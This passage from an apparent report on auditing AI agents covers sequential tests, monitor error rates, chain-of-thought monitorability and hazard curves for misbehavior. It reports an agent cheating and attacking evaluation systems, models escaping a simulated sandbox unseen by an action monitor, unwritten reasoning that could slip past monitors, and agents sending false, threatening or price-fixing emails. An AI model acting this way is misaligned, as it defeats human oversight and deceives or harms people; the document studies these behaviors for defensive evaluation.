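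## Whether one unfinished run can support a verdict

AISI describes a hacking test that a configuration mistake had made impossible to solve. The model kept trying to cheat anyway, and ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems. An auditor who sees this behavior can call the run bad before it ends.

If an auditor finds no misbehavior in the first 200 steps of an unfinished run, they can still only predict how the agent will behave in the rest. Researchers have built tools for predicting how a run will turn out, but most of them predict whether the agent will complete its task correctly. The auditor also needs to judge the steps already taken reliably, because even small errors in those judgments can ruin a test for rare misbehavior.

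### From scores to evidence

A verifier typically scores a run after each action, for example by estimating the probability that the agent will succeed. But an evaluator can't tell from a score of 0.3 after the fourth action whether to stop the run. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026; first version December 2025) turns such scores into a test that limits false alarms, which are flags on runs that would have ended with the right answer.

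They begin with calibration runs, whose outcomes they already know. If S₁ to Sₜ are the verifier's scores up to step t, the evidence that a run will fail is

Mₜ = p(S₁, …, Sₜ | wrong answer) / p(S₁, …, Sₜ | right answer)

This is a likelihood ratio, like the one that compared a 5% agent with a 1% agent, and it would be an e-process if anyone knew the two probabilities exactly. Since nobody does, the researchers train a separate classifier for each step. It takes all the scores so far and estimates the chance gₜ that the run will succeed. Bayes' rule then gives

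Mₜ = (1 − gₜ)/gₜ × π/(1 − π)

where π is the share of calibration runs that succeeded. Suppose 60% of them did, and the classifier gives a new run a 20% chance after its third step. Then M is 4 × 1.5 = 6, so scores like these are six times as common in failing runs as in successful ones.

The classifier has to consider all the scores together because the steps of a run are not independent. An agent that misreads its task at the start may get low scores for the next five steps. If each low score is twice as common in failing runs as in successful ones, multiplying the five ratios gives 32, which is past the usual threshold of 20. But all five scores reflect the same mistake, so the true ratio may be little more than 2. For the same reason, an auditor counting bad runs gets ten observations from ten runs of 500 steps, not 5,000.

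### Setting the threshold

Sadhuka and colleagues train the classifiers on half of the calibration runs and use the other half to set the alarm threshold. For each successful run in that other half, they calculate M after every step and keep the highest value, which shows how suspicious a good run can look at its worst moment. The threshold is one of the highest of these values. With 200 successful runs and the settings below, it would be the fifth highest.

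The guarantee uses two numbers. The false-alarm rate is at most α, unless an unlucky set of calibration runs has put the threshold too low, and the chance of that is at most δ. With very few calibration runs, even the highest maximum may be too low. If all n successful runs happen to come from the least suspicious 95%, for example, their maxima say nothing about the other 5%. The chance of this is (1 − α)ⁿ, so the method needs

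n ≥ log δ / log(1 − α)

With α and δ both at 5%, the method needs at least 59 successful runs. With fewer, it sets the threshold at infinity and never raises an alarm. The same calculation gives the 59 clean runs needed to rule out a 5% bad-run rate.

The requirement is higher in practice because the classifiers use half of the data. If 57% of runs succeed, getting 59 successes in each half takes about 207 runs. The overall false-alarm rate can also be as high as α + δ, or 10% here. To cap that rate at 5%, Sadhuka and colleagues would set α at 4.5% and δ at 0.5%, which raises the minimum from 59 successful runs to 116.

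### How well it worked

They tested the method on six sets of questions with three agents. The verifiers were fairly weak. Their AUROC, the chance that a verifier rates a random successful run above a random failed one, ranged from 0.59 to 0.70, where 0.5 is guessing. The table shows the results on HotpotQA, whose questions require several pieces of information, with a permitted false-alarm rate of 40%:

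| Method | Failing runs caught | Successful runs wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Raw verifier, alarm when the score falls below 0.4 | 84% | 60% |
| Estimated ratio with a textbook threshold | 84% | 41% |
| Raw verifier with a calibrated threshold | 36% | 12% |
| E-valuator | 78% | 31% |

E-valuator caught more failing runs than any other method that stayed within the limit. It was also faster, flagging failing runs on the MATH dataset after 5.5 steps on average with a 30% limit, while the other methods took at least 6.8. In one comparison on MATH, stopping flagged runs cut the agent's token use to 84% of its usual level but lowered its accuracy from 57% to 49%.

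The textbook threshold in the table is a randomized version of Ville's, which normally needs no calibration. It exceeded its limit on four of the six datasets, probably because the ratio was only an estimate. Ville's inequality requires that the evidence against a good run doesn't grow on average. If estimation errors make it grow by just 2% per step, it will average about 7 instead of 1 after 100 steps, and the inequality guarantees only that at most 36% of good runs will reach 20. E-valuator avoids this problem by setting its threshold from the estimated values that real successful runs reached.

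A well-calibrated verifier doesn't solve the problem either. Sadhuka and colleagues imagine one that gives 99% of runs a 0.5% chance of success and the other 1% a 50% chance, and both estimates are accurate. The first group is so large that it produces about half of all successes, so an evaluator who rejects every run with a score below 1% would reject about half of the successful runs.

### A wrong answer is not a bad act

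E-valuator predicts whether an agent will give a wrong answer. This doesn't show whether the run is harmful, because an agent can copy a file of passwords and still give the right answer. Sadhuka and colleagues leave the detection of harmful runs to future work.

If the method predicted misbehavior as well as it predicted wrong answers on HotpotQA, it would flag 31.5% of runs from the agent that misbehaves 1% of the time and 33.4% from the agent that misbehaves 5% of the time. An auditor who counted flags as bad runs would need about 6,700 runs to tell the two agents apart. Early flags could help decide which runs a person should review, but they can't replace a count of actual bad runs.

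An auditor may worry more about missing bad runs than about flagging good ones. Sadhuka and colleagues note that the method can limit misses if the two hypotheses are swapped. But setting the threshold then requires at least 59 bad calibration runs, and an agent that misbehaves in 5% of its runs takes about 1,180 runs to produce that many. The fixed test for the whole audit needs only 181 runs. Researchers could build agents that misbehave more often, but the calibration runs might then not resemble the runs under test, and the guarantee requires that they do.

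That requirement is easy to break. Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026), in *CURA*, watched an agent do 361 tasks on a desktop computer and calibrated an alarm on its successful runs. When they gave the agent a stronger planning model, the false-alarm rate tripled. In *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (2026), a study of robots, a monitor that kept updating its threshold wrongly flagged 8% to 9% of successful episodes in ordinary simulations, but 19% to 37% when several changes occurred at once. Five calibration runs on real robots were too few to set a 10% limit, which takes 29 runs by the formula above.

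*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) found that a monitor got worse after its agent changed and recovered after recalibration. An auditor should therefore do new calibration runs for each new model or harness, though these use up part of a short access period.

### What shows before the end

Kumar and colleagues' monitor looks for signs that an agent is struggling, such as long outputs, familiar screens and phrases like "not working". With false alarms limited to 10%, it flagged 42% of the 71 failed runs, typically 31 steps before they ended, and 6.6% of the successful ones. That warning is useful, especially because the agent claimed success at the end of 64 of the failed runs and never declared failure.

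The monitor worked best on long, unproductive runs. It caught 61% of failures on tasks that involved several applications, but none on document or media-player tasks, where the agent tended to fail quickly and without visible trouble. In one document task, the agent correctly carried out a plan that was itself wrong, and nothing in its behavior revealed this. Misbehavior could easily be just as quick and hard to detect, since an agent can open a file of passwords in one step without struggling. Kumar and colleagues didn't test agents that try to evade the monitor.

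A run's outcome is harder to predict midway than at the end. *Last Step Matters* (2026) studied an agent that searched the web for hard-to-find answers. Halfway through, the agent's stated confidence had an AUROC of only 0.56, and another model watching from outside reached 0.68. By the end, the agent's confidence reached 0.93 and the outside model 0.81. A monitor can also react to a problem that the agent is about to fix. In *AgentForesight* (2026), which tested an auditor of unfinished runs, one false alarm came after an agent checking algebra had marked a correct answer as wrong. The agent corrected itself at the next step.

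Stopping runs on the basis of such predictions can bias the estimated bad-run rate, even if the auditor uses the Kaplan–Meier method to calculate it. The auditor can avoid this bias by continuing a random fifth of the low-risk runs and counting each of them five times. Suppose a monitor rates 80 of 100 runs as low risk at the halfway point. The auditor continues the other 20 and a random 16 of the 80. If three of the 20 and one of the 16 turn out bad, the estimated rate is 3 + 5 = 8 in 100. Stopping the remaining 64 runs halfway saves about a third of the tokens, but each bad run among the 16 moves the estimate by five percentage points.

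### When the scorer makes mistakes

A monitor may misjudge a run even after the run has ended. In *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing*, Yan, Gao and colleagues (2026) examined 510 alarms from three safety monitors, covering four monitor-dataset pairings. Of these alarms, 239 were raised on safe runs, with the share ranging from 39.4% to 57.9% across the pairings.

A stricter cutoff wouldn't have fixed this, because true and false alarms got similar scores. When the researchers took the 104 alarms that the monitors had scored as safest, 50 were false, compared with about 49 expected from a random choice. The researchers' own ranking method, which also learns from 40 runs known to be safe, found 65. The method could help reviewers clear false alarms sooner, but it doesn't find bad runs that the monitors missed.

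These percentages are shares of the alarms, so they depend on how common bad runs are. If a verifier catches every bad run and wrongly flags 2% of clean ones, false alarms make up 28% of its alarms when the agent misbehaves in 5% of runs, and 66% when it misbehaves in 1%. A 2% rate is realistic for a good monitor, since the auditor in *AgentForesight* wrongly flagged 4 of 169 safe runs, or 2.4%.

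An auditor who treats every flag as a bad run will get the running example badly wrong:

| | Agent with a 1% rate | Agent with a 5% rate |
|---|---|---|
| Share of runs flagged | 2.98% | 6.90% |
| Condemned by the 181-run test if scoring is perfect | 3.6% | 95.1% |
| Condemned if 2% of clean runs are flagged | 63% | 99.6% |

The fixed test now classifies the good agent as bad more than half the time. Testing after every run doesn't help, because the false flags make the evidence against the good agent grow on average. The sequential test with thresholds at 20 and 1/20 classifies the good agent as bad about 64% of the time.

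The simplest fix is to have a person check every flagged run. In 181 runs, the good agent produces about five flags and the bad one about 12 or 13. At half an hour per run, checking the flagged runs takes three to six hours, compared with 90 hours for all 181 runs. If the reviewer identifies every false alarm, the original test works again with its threshold of five confirmed bad runs.

The auditor can instead correct the null hypothesis and test whether the agent's flag rate is 2.98% or 6.9%. This takes more runs because the ratio between the two rates is smaller. The smallest fixed-length test within the 5% error limits grows from 181 runs to 331, with the alarm set at 16 flags. In the sequential test, a flag multiplies the evidence by about 2.3 instead of 5, while an unflagged run still multiplies it by 0.96. The minimum average number of runs needed to catch the 5% agent rises from 73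 to about 153.

This correction works only if the auditor knows the verifier's false-positive rate. If the rate is 4% but the auditor assumes 2%, the new test will reject the good agent about 58% of the time. Four false alarms in 169 runs are compatible with any rate from about 0.6% to 6%, and measuring a 2% rate to within half a percentage point takes about 3,000 clean runs. For an audit of this size, having a person check the flags takes much less work.

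Neither repair, as described, accounts for bad runs that the verifier misses. If the verifier misses one in five, the agent that misbehaves in 5% of runs appears to do so in only 4%, and its chance of passing the 181-run test after human review rises from 4.9% to about 15%. Checking some unflagged runs helps only a little, because about 1% of them would be bad and a reviewer who reads 50 would have a 41% chance of finding at least one.

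A better way to measure misses is to run the verifier on misbehavior that people have already identified. AISI did this with a monitor for cheating, after revising the monitor several times to reduce false alarms. AISI still treats its counts of cheating as lower bounds.

### Reading thirteen million tokens

Long runs make scoring harder because a verifier has more chances to make a mistake. If a judge model wrongly flags one output in 1,000, and its errors are independent, a run of 580 outputs has a 44% chance of at least one false flag. Keeping that chance to 2% would require an error rate of about one in 29,000 outputs.

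The run in which an agent produced a machine-learning paper had 580 outputs from the main agent alone. A person would need about 650 hours to read the run's 13 million tokens. Pilditch and colleagues therefore had Claude Opus 4.7 label the main agent's outputs by kind of work, such as debugging or writing. The model was given each output with up to three outputs on either side, and labelled it five times. All five labels agreed for 81.7% of the outputs.

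The researchers stress that matching labels are not necessarily accurate. The same model can make the same mistake five times, so five matching labels are much weaker evidence than agreement among five independent experts. Checking the labels would require people to classify a sample themselves. The judge can also overlook something and omit a label. Only two of the 580 outputs were labeled as forming hypotheses, which could mean that the agent had few ideas or that the judge recorded only the main activity in each output.

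The sub-agents are even harder to follow. The software labelled them by what the main agent asked them to do, which may differ from what they did. Pilditch and colleagues also traced 922 cases in which one agent read a file after another had written to it, but the purpose of 558 of them remained unclear. An auditor looking for a leaked secret could find that a file passed from one agent to another, but not why.

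Checks against outside records are more reliable than a judge's impression. The researchers could not confirm 18 of the 46 references in the agent's paper, compared with 4 of 69 in a human-written paper on the same question. A missing record doesn't prove that a reference is invented, but a reviewer then knows which reference to check. Auditors can also check logs of deleted files, sent messages and network connections, which don't depend on the agent's description of its work.

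Pilditch and colleagues designed their software to let a reviewer trace a label back to the original passage, which makes a verdict on one run easier to check. But the run is still a single observation, and they note that analyzing it better can't make up for having too few runs.

### How much of the reasoning remains visible

What an agent writes while planning, called its chain of thought, is often the best clue to what it will do next. An auditor who reads that the agent intends to delete the logs can stop the run before that happens. The chain of thought and the agent's actions are among the main things monitors read.

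A model's written reasoning is becoming a less complete record of how it reaches its answers. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's findings, GPT-6 Astra could solve mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing down any working. The limit for models AISI had tested earlier was about six minutes. These problems tested ability and don't show that the model hides plans, but a model that can do this much unwritten reasoning could work out a short plan without writing any of it down.

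AISI also asked models to leave specified content out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than earlier ones but still had trouble keeping it up over tens of thousands of words, which is somewhat reassuring for very long runs. However, the models were following explicit instructions, and AISI has no figures on how often they leave things out in ordinary use.

OpenAI researchers including Pachocki (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, found that as basic training makes models better at predicting text, they also reason better without written steps. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, can increase its control over what it writes. The researchers call both abilities imperfect indicators of how easy a model is to monitor, but they expect monitoring through written reasoning to become harder as models improve.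 In AISI's technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write that some of the properties that monitoring relies on are weakening faster than they anticipated.

If the reasoning is missing, auditors have to rely on actions. AISI tested this too, by telling models to try to escape from a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what a program can reach, while a monitor watched only their actions. A pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards turned off refused to try in 64% of runs. Excluding those refusals, 45% of its attempts in the weakest sandbox succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The monitor caught nearly all escapes that required the most complicated actions.

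If an agent misbehaves in 5% of its runs and an auditor misses 45% of those, the auditor would see a misbehavior rate of 2.75%. The agent would then pass the 181-run test 44% of the time, even if a person checked every flag.

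## Whether bad behavior comes early, late or at a steady rate

An auditor may know when bad behavior usually starts even without being able to predict how a particular unfinished run will end. The choice between many short runs and a few long ones depends on whether the hazard, the chance that bad behavior starts at a given point if it hasn't already, rises, falls or stays the same during a run. Researchers have often measured how the hazard of task failure changes during a run, but have rarely done so for misbehavior.

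### What a clean first tenth is worth

Suppose three agents each misbehave in 5% of their 1,000-step runs, and an auditor watches only the first 100 steps. The agents differ in how their hazard changes during a run:

| Hazard | Runs that go bad in the first 100 steps | Chance that a run goes bad later if those steps are clean | Clean 100-step runs needed to rule out a 5% rate over 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
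| Falling | 4% | 1.0% | 74 |
| Constant | 0.51% | 4.5% | 585 |
| Rising | 0.05% | 4.95% | 5,990 |

If the hazard falls during the run, a clean start is strong evidence about the rest, because it cuts the risk of bad behavior from 5% to 1%. If the hazard is constant, a clean first tenth of the run lowers the risk by about a tenth. If the hazard rises, a clean start lowers the risk by almost nothing.

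The run counts in the last column give 95% confidence, but only an auditor who knows how the hazard changes over a run can use them. If the runs are full-length, 59 clean runs are still enough however the hazard changes. They take 59,000 steps, which is eight times as many as the short runs need if the hazard falls and a tenth as many if it rises. An auditor who wrongly assumes a falling hazard, and clears any agent after 74 clean short runs, will clear the agent with the rising hazard 96% of the time.

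Whether the risk of bad behavior falls over time matters even more for a job with no end date. *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) considers the moments at which an agent could break a safety rule. If the chance of a violation at each of those moments never falls below some fixed level above zero, however well the agent has behaved so far, a violation is certain to happen eventually as long as such moments keep arising. With one such moment a day and a 0.1% chance of a violation each time, the chance of at least one violation reaches 63% after 1,000 days. But if the daily chance starts at 1% and halves every day, the total chance stays below 2% however long the agent runs.

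### Evidence from failed tasks

The largest body of data concerns tasks that agents fail to complete. METR summarizes an agent's ability by its 50% time horizon, which is how long a task takes a human when the agent has a 50% chance of completing it. The philosopher Toby Ord suggested in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) that agents fail at a constant rate per minute of human work. If so, an agent's 80% horizon should be about a third of its 50% horizon. METR's earlier paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, found it to be between a sixth and a quarter.

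A falling hazard would explain the difference. Statisticians often describe such patterns with a Weibull curve, in which the chance of lasting until time t is

S(t) = exp(−(t/s)^κ)

Here s sets the time scale and κ sets the shape. The hazard falls if κ is below 1, stays constant if it is 1 and rises if it is above 1. Ratios from four to six correspond to κ values from about 0.8 down to 0.6. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) cites a later analysis that put κ between 0.6 and 0.9 for state-of-the-art models, and quotes Ord's new conclusion that "AI agents probably don't have a constant hazard rate". With a κ of 0.7, the first tenth of a run would carry about a fifth of the total hazard, so watching only that tenth would be about twice as informative as under a constant hazard.

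The paper also argues that these curves can't show how the hazard changes within a task, because they compare different tasks. Suppose half of all tasks have a hazard of 10% an hour and the other half have none. In the first hour, 5% of all runs fail. After 20 hours, most runs on the dangerous tasks have failed, so those tasks account for only 11% of the runs still going, and the overall hazard has dropped to about 1% an hour. The hazard within each task hasn't changed, so an agent that has worked cleanly on a dangerous task for 20 hours still has a 10% chance of failing in the next hour.

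Mixing unlike tasks always pushes the overall curve toward a falling hazard, so the hazard could be rising within each task even if the overall curve is flat. Evaluators can avoid this problem by running the same task repeatedly.

*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) varied the length of the same kinds of task across 10,664 trajectories. A constant hazard, meaning the same chance of failure at every step, fit best in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. In the rest, success followed a cliff, with strong models staying almost perfect up to a critical length and then failing. A test shorter than that would miss the failure. The paper compared only a constant hazard, a cliff and a straight-line decline in success, so it didn't test whether a falling hazard would fit better.

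All of this evidence is about competence. An agent that loses count halfway through a ledger has failed at its task, but it hasn't misbehaved.

### Agents that lose sight of their goal

Experiments on goal drift, an agent's tendency to move away from the goal its instructions set, come closer to what an auditor cares about. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put four models in charge of a simulated investment fund. In one setting, the agent had to reduce the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in, but first had to pursue profit as a means to that end. After up to 64 simulated quarters, it had to notice that this phase was over and return to its original goal. The researchers ran every setting 20 times. They scored drift from 0 to 1 by comparing the agent's choices with those of the same model in a run without distractions such as the profit phase. If the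 agent put 80% of its budget into stocks that served its original goal in that run and 60% in the test, its score was 0.2.

All four models drifted more after a longer temporary phase, but to very different degrees. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 quarters. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's purchases never received a drift score above zero in 240 runs, some with temporary phases of more than 90,000 tokens. At worst, it kept a few stocks it should have sold.

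The agents apparently drifted because they copied the pattern of their own earlier behavior. The length of the text doesn't seem to have been the main cause, since most of the drift disappeared when the researchers replaced the temporary phase with one equally long message that repeated a single token. When they kept the messages to the agent but replaced its replies with nonsense, drift increased with the number of these replies. Arike and colleagues call this result only suggestive, because most of the correlations behind it were not statistically significant.

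These agents went wrong when their job changed after a long stretch of doing something else, which suggests that counting steps is a poor way to design a long test. An agent could complete 1,000 uniform steps without trouble and still fail when its instructions first change, so an auditor should include such changes in the test.

*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment in March 2026 with newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B, with ten runs per setting. When the agent received emails and news articles urging it to give up profit for the environment, GPT-4o mini still drifted, but none of the newer models did over 30 steps, apart from minor fluctuations.

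The researchers then gave each newer model the record of a run in which GPT-4o mini had drifted from its goal, and had the new model continue the run for ten steps. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued the drift. The versions of Gemini and Claude that reason before acting usually recognized the correct goal but had trouble returning to it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini reliably recovered.

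In a version with a temporary goal, models had more trouble recovering after a longer history. When the temporary phase in GPT-4o mini's record lasted 16 steps, two models consistently returned to zero drift within ten steps. When it lasted 32 steps, only GPT-5.1 did. Most of the others invested new money correctly but kept the old stocks.

Auditors could use this method to see how an agent behaves with a long history without running it for weeks. They would give the agent the history and watch its next few steps. The test's reliability depends on that history, and a record from a weaker model may contain mistakes that the agent would never have made itself.

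Drift was much weaker in a second setting, an emergency room, where most models recovered fully after taking over from GPT-4o mini. The agent had instructions to put insured patients first but faced pressure to treat the sickest first. An agent that treated the sickest first would score as drifting, though many people would prefer that choice. A drift score therefore measures disobedience, and an auditor still has to decide whether the disobedience is bad. The models in these experiments are about a year old or older.

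*Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) reports far more alarming results, with agents beginning to drift after a median of 73 interactions and then deteriorating faster and faster. These figures come from 847 simulated workflows, in which Rath modeled the agents' behavior instead of observing it and set the correct answers through the simulation's parameters. The results follow from the model's assumptions, so they should carry almost no weight against measurements on real agents.

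### Breakdowns in a vending business

In *Vending-Bench*, Backlund and Petersson (2025) gave agents a simple, long-running job. Each agent ran a simulated vending machine, starting with $500 and paying a $2 daily fee. It ordered stock by email, set prices and collected the cash. A run lasted up to 2,000 messages and typically used about 25 million tokens. Each model had five runs.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet ended with an average of $2,218 in cash and stock, but in one of its runs it sold nothing at all. Every model had runs that fell apart. An obvious suspect was memory, because the agents could see only the last 30,000 tokens of their history, plus any notes they had saved. But the day on which sales stopped had little to do with the day on which this window filled up:

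| Model | Average day sales stopped | Average day the window was full |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 102 | 51 |
| o3-mini | 86 | 52 |
| GPT-4o | 65 | 50 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 25 | 111 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 8 | 32 |

Across nine models, the correlation between when the context window filled and when the model stopped selling was 0.167. With so few models, that figure is compatible with anything from a moderate negative correlation to a strong positive one. The individual cases are stronger evidence against a close link, since two models stopped selling long before the window was full and Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept selling for 51 days after it filled.

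The breakdowns usually began with a small misunderstanding. A supplier's email gave a delivery date, and the agent tried to restock the machine that morning, before the goods had arrived. When this failed, the agent treated it as a crisis. In its shortest run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet decided to close the business, then reported the continuing $2 fee to the FBI as a cybercrime. Claude 3.5 Haiku accused a supplier of keeping its money and threatened it with "total nuclear legal intervention".

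If each delivery carries some risk of such a misunderstanding, the chance of bad behavior depends on the number of deliveries and needn't otherwise rise over time. An auditor could then learn roughly as much from many short runs that each contain a delivery as from one long run. A long run would still be needed to see how far an agent escalates after a misunderstanding, because Haiku's threats escalated over many days.

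These agents had lost track of the facts rather than secretly pursuing a different goal, and better models or clearer delivery emails might prevent most of these failures. But the supplier gets the same threatening email whatever the cause, so an auditor should count it as bad conduct and record the cause separately.

### Misconduct that became rarer

Andon Labs, the company behind Vending-Bench, later extended the test to a simulated year and added a version called the Arena, in which several agents compete (*AutoVend*, 2026). In *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce*, Li, Acquisti and colleagues (2026) examined 2,583 emails that agents sent each other in 20 Arena runs with 13 models. They classed 12.6% of the emails as misaligned, meaning that the email contained a false factual claim, manipulation, a threat or a proposal to fix prices. The agents'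 instructions were to run their business profitably and did not mention honesty or deception.

The odds that an email was misaligned fell by about 10% every 30 days (odds ratio 0.895, 95% confidence interval 0.836 to 0.959). Over a year, this reduces the odds to about a quarter of their starting value. If 20% of an agent's emails were misaligned at the start, about 6% would be at the end. The researchers had expected the share of misaligned emails to rise, because agents might lose coherence during the year and would have less reason to protect their relationships near the end.

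Li, Acquisti and colleagues offer three explanations for the decline in bad behavior. Agents may test early on what they can get away with and then settle into a routine. They may stop trying to influence their competitors as the end approaches. Or the worst agents may go bankrupt, leaving better-behaved ones to write the later emails. Bankruptcies can't explain all of the decline, because it was almost the same (odds ratio 0.89) when the researchers compared each agent only with itself.

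This is the most direct evidence here about conduct over a long period, and it contradicts the idea that conduct must get worse with time. Long runs still aren't safe, because the odds ratio applies to each email, and an agent that sends more emails has more chances to send a bad one. By the end of the year, 59 of the 79 agents had sent at least one misaligned email, so about three quarters of the runs were bad by the auditor's definition.

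It is also unclear how much of this was deliberate. About 65% of the misaligned emails made false factual claims, such as that the agent had sent a payment. Agents could have checked every false payment claim in their own ledger, and in 73% of cases they had read the ledger within the previous simulated day. Of the 218 misaligned emails with an available summary of the agent's reasoning, the summary confirmed a bad intention for 33, but for none of the 131 with false factual claims. These are minimum figures, because a summary can leave out an intention. In 69 other emails, which looked harmless, the reasoning showed that the agent knew it was misrepresenting something.

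The labels also have weaknesses. A language model assigned them, and one of the researchers checked 50 by hand. The reported accuracy implies that the model's first pass identified four of the seven misaligned emails in that sample. If it missed misaligned emails at the same rate all year, the downward trend would still hold.

Two other conditions were more strongly associated with misconduct than the passing of a month. The odds of misconduct were 1.58 times as high when the sender was short of stock, and 1.65 times as high when the recipient had recently sent it a misaligned email. An auditor can create both conditions on the first day by giving the agent an empty storeroom and a dishonest competitor. These are correlations, so the auditor would have to test whether the conditions cause misconduct, but that wouldn't take a simulated year.

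### What survival curves show

None of these studies of conduct measured the hazard itself. A survival curve does, by plotting the share of runs in which an event has not happened yet. If h₁ is the hazard at the first step, h₂ at the second and so on, the share left after t steps is

S(t) = (1 − h₁) × (1 − h₂) × … × (1 − hₜ)

If the hazard is constant, the survival curve falls by the same proportion at each step. If the hazard decreases over time, the curve drops at first and then flattens. If the hazard increases, the curve starts almost flat and then steepens. Censored runs count as clean up to their last step and are then left out of the calculation.

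Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung (2026), in *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, drew such curves for 84,540 runs of eight models, all small or old by current standards. They adapted a well-known experiment in which children can eat one marshmallow now or wait and get two. At each of 20 steps, the model could wait or end the run by taking the smaller reward.

In 6.2% of runs, the model gave in at the first step, and by the end 17.6% had done so. The hazard was therefore 6.2% at the first step and about 0.7% per step afterwards. But this average hid three patterns:

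- GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku had a low, nearly constant hazard.
- Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-OSS-20B tended to give in right at the start.
- Llama 3.1 8B and Devstral Small had one peak early and another late.

An auditor who concluded from testing Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite that bad behavior comes early, and then tested Devstral Small for only a few steps, would miss its late peak.

Part of the early drop may come from mixing unlike runs. The researchers told some models to act as a child and others as an adult, and the odds of giving in at any step were 8.65 times as high for the child. Child-role runs would fail quickly and drop out of the calculation, lowering the combined hazard. Mixing can't explain a late peak, because combining runs with constant hazards can only produce a falling hazard, so the hazard of those two models must have risen in at least some conditions.

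The models' explanations also changed over time. They often mentioned temptation early on, and later wrote more about tiredness or weighing costs and benefits. Bogdanov and colleagues think that the models were probably repeating how people talk about waiting, and that nothing inside them was running out. The rules allowed the models to take the reward at any time, so taking it was not misbehavior. The study shows that the shape of the hazard can differ between models, but it does not show the shape for serious misconduct.

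*Time-to-Inconsistency* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2025) studied how long models stick to a correct answer when someone keeps challenging it. Nine models answered 700 questions. After each correct answer, the researchers made up to eight challenges, such as an emotional appeal or a claim that experts disagree. Over 36,951 turns, the risk of giving in accelerated as the conversation continued.

An abrupt change between one challenge and the next sharply raised the risk of failure. More total change over the conversation seemed to lower the risk, which the researchers take as a sign that models adapt. This second finding is doubtful because longer conversations have more time to accumulate change, so the change may be a result of the model going longer without failing, not the cause. The paper also reports that the quarter of conversations with the most accumulated change failed sooner, after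 about four turns, while low-risk conversations lasted nearly all eight.

The acceleration matters for an agent that has to withstand a persistent manipulator. It is weak evidence about an agent that works alone for a week, because eight hostile turns is a very short span and such an agent may not be under pressure from anyone.

### The missing measurement

To choose between short and long runs, auditors need hazard curves for concerning behavior in current agents, measured over runs as long as the agents' real work. The statistical methods already exist, and *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (2026) notes that researchers have used tens of thousands of trajectories to estimate hazards per step. It adds that evaluations seldom record the data this requires for each attempt. For each run, evaluators would have to record when the first bad act occurred,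 what kind it was, and when and why the run ended.

The reason a run ends matters because an agent that finishes its task can no longer misbehave in that run. Suppose that in every hour, 1% of the agents still working misbehave and half finish. About 2% of runs will involve misbehavior. If the evaluator treats finished runs as censored, the survival curve gives a 9.6% chance of misbehavior within ten hours. The 2% applies to this mix of jobs, while the 9.6% applies to a job that takes ten hours, provided that long jobs are no riskier per hour than short ones.

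Only runs in which the agent misbehaves show when misbehavior starts. An evaluator needs about 23 of them to tell whether the risk of misbehavior at each moment is constant or grows in proportion to the time elapsed, accepting a 5% chance of mistaking either pattern for the other. If an agent misbehaves in 5% of runs, it would take about 460 runs to get that many. This is practical when each run lasts a few hours but not when each lasts a month.

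Evaluators could start with common misbehavior, such as cheating on coding tasks. An agent that cheats in half of its runs would produce 23 bad runs in about 46 attempts. Many evaluators also already have recorded trajectories in which someone only has to mark where the cheating began. But rare and serious misconduct might follow a different curve. Chen and colleagues list it as an open question whether any general theory can predict how reliable agents are on long tasks. Without such a theory, evaluators would have to measure the curve again for each new model.

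## How many runs a rare behavior takes

The rarer a behavior is, the fewer runs show it, and the less evidence an auditor has about when it starts or how often it happens. An auditor who never sees the behavior can still estimate an upper limit on its rate, but lowering that limit by a factor of ten takes ten times as many runs without the behavior.

### The rule of three

An agent with a bad-run rate of p gets through n independent runs without a bad one with probability (1 − p)^n. To rule out the rate p with 95% confidence, the auditor needs enough clean runs to bring this probability down to 5%:

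(1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p. The auditor therefore needs about 3/p clean runs, which statisticians call the rule of three. It also works in reverse, so n clean runs rule out rates above about 3/n. The last column uses the $10 that one of AISI's hacking runs cost on average:

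| Rate to rule out | Clean runs for 95% confidence | Clean runs for 99% confidence | Cost at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 90 | $590 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 | $2,990 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 | $29,950 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 46,050 | about $300,000 |
| 0.0001% | 2,995,731 | 4,605,168 | about $30 million |

Raising confidence from 95% to 99% takes only about 50% more runs, but detecting a much rarer behavior can take many times more.

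These figures are minimums because they assume no bad runs. Ruling out a 1% rate while allowing one bad run takes 473 runs instead of 299, and allowing two takes 628. Requiring zero bad runs also fails many acceptable agents. An agent with a 1% rate has only a 55% chance of completing 59 runs without a bad one, and an agent would need a rate below 0.09% to pass that test 95% of the time. The fixed test in the running example therefore uses 181 runs and allows four bad ones.

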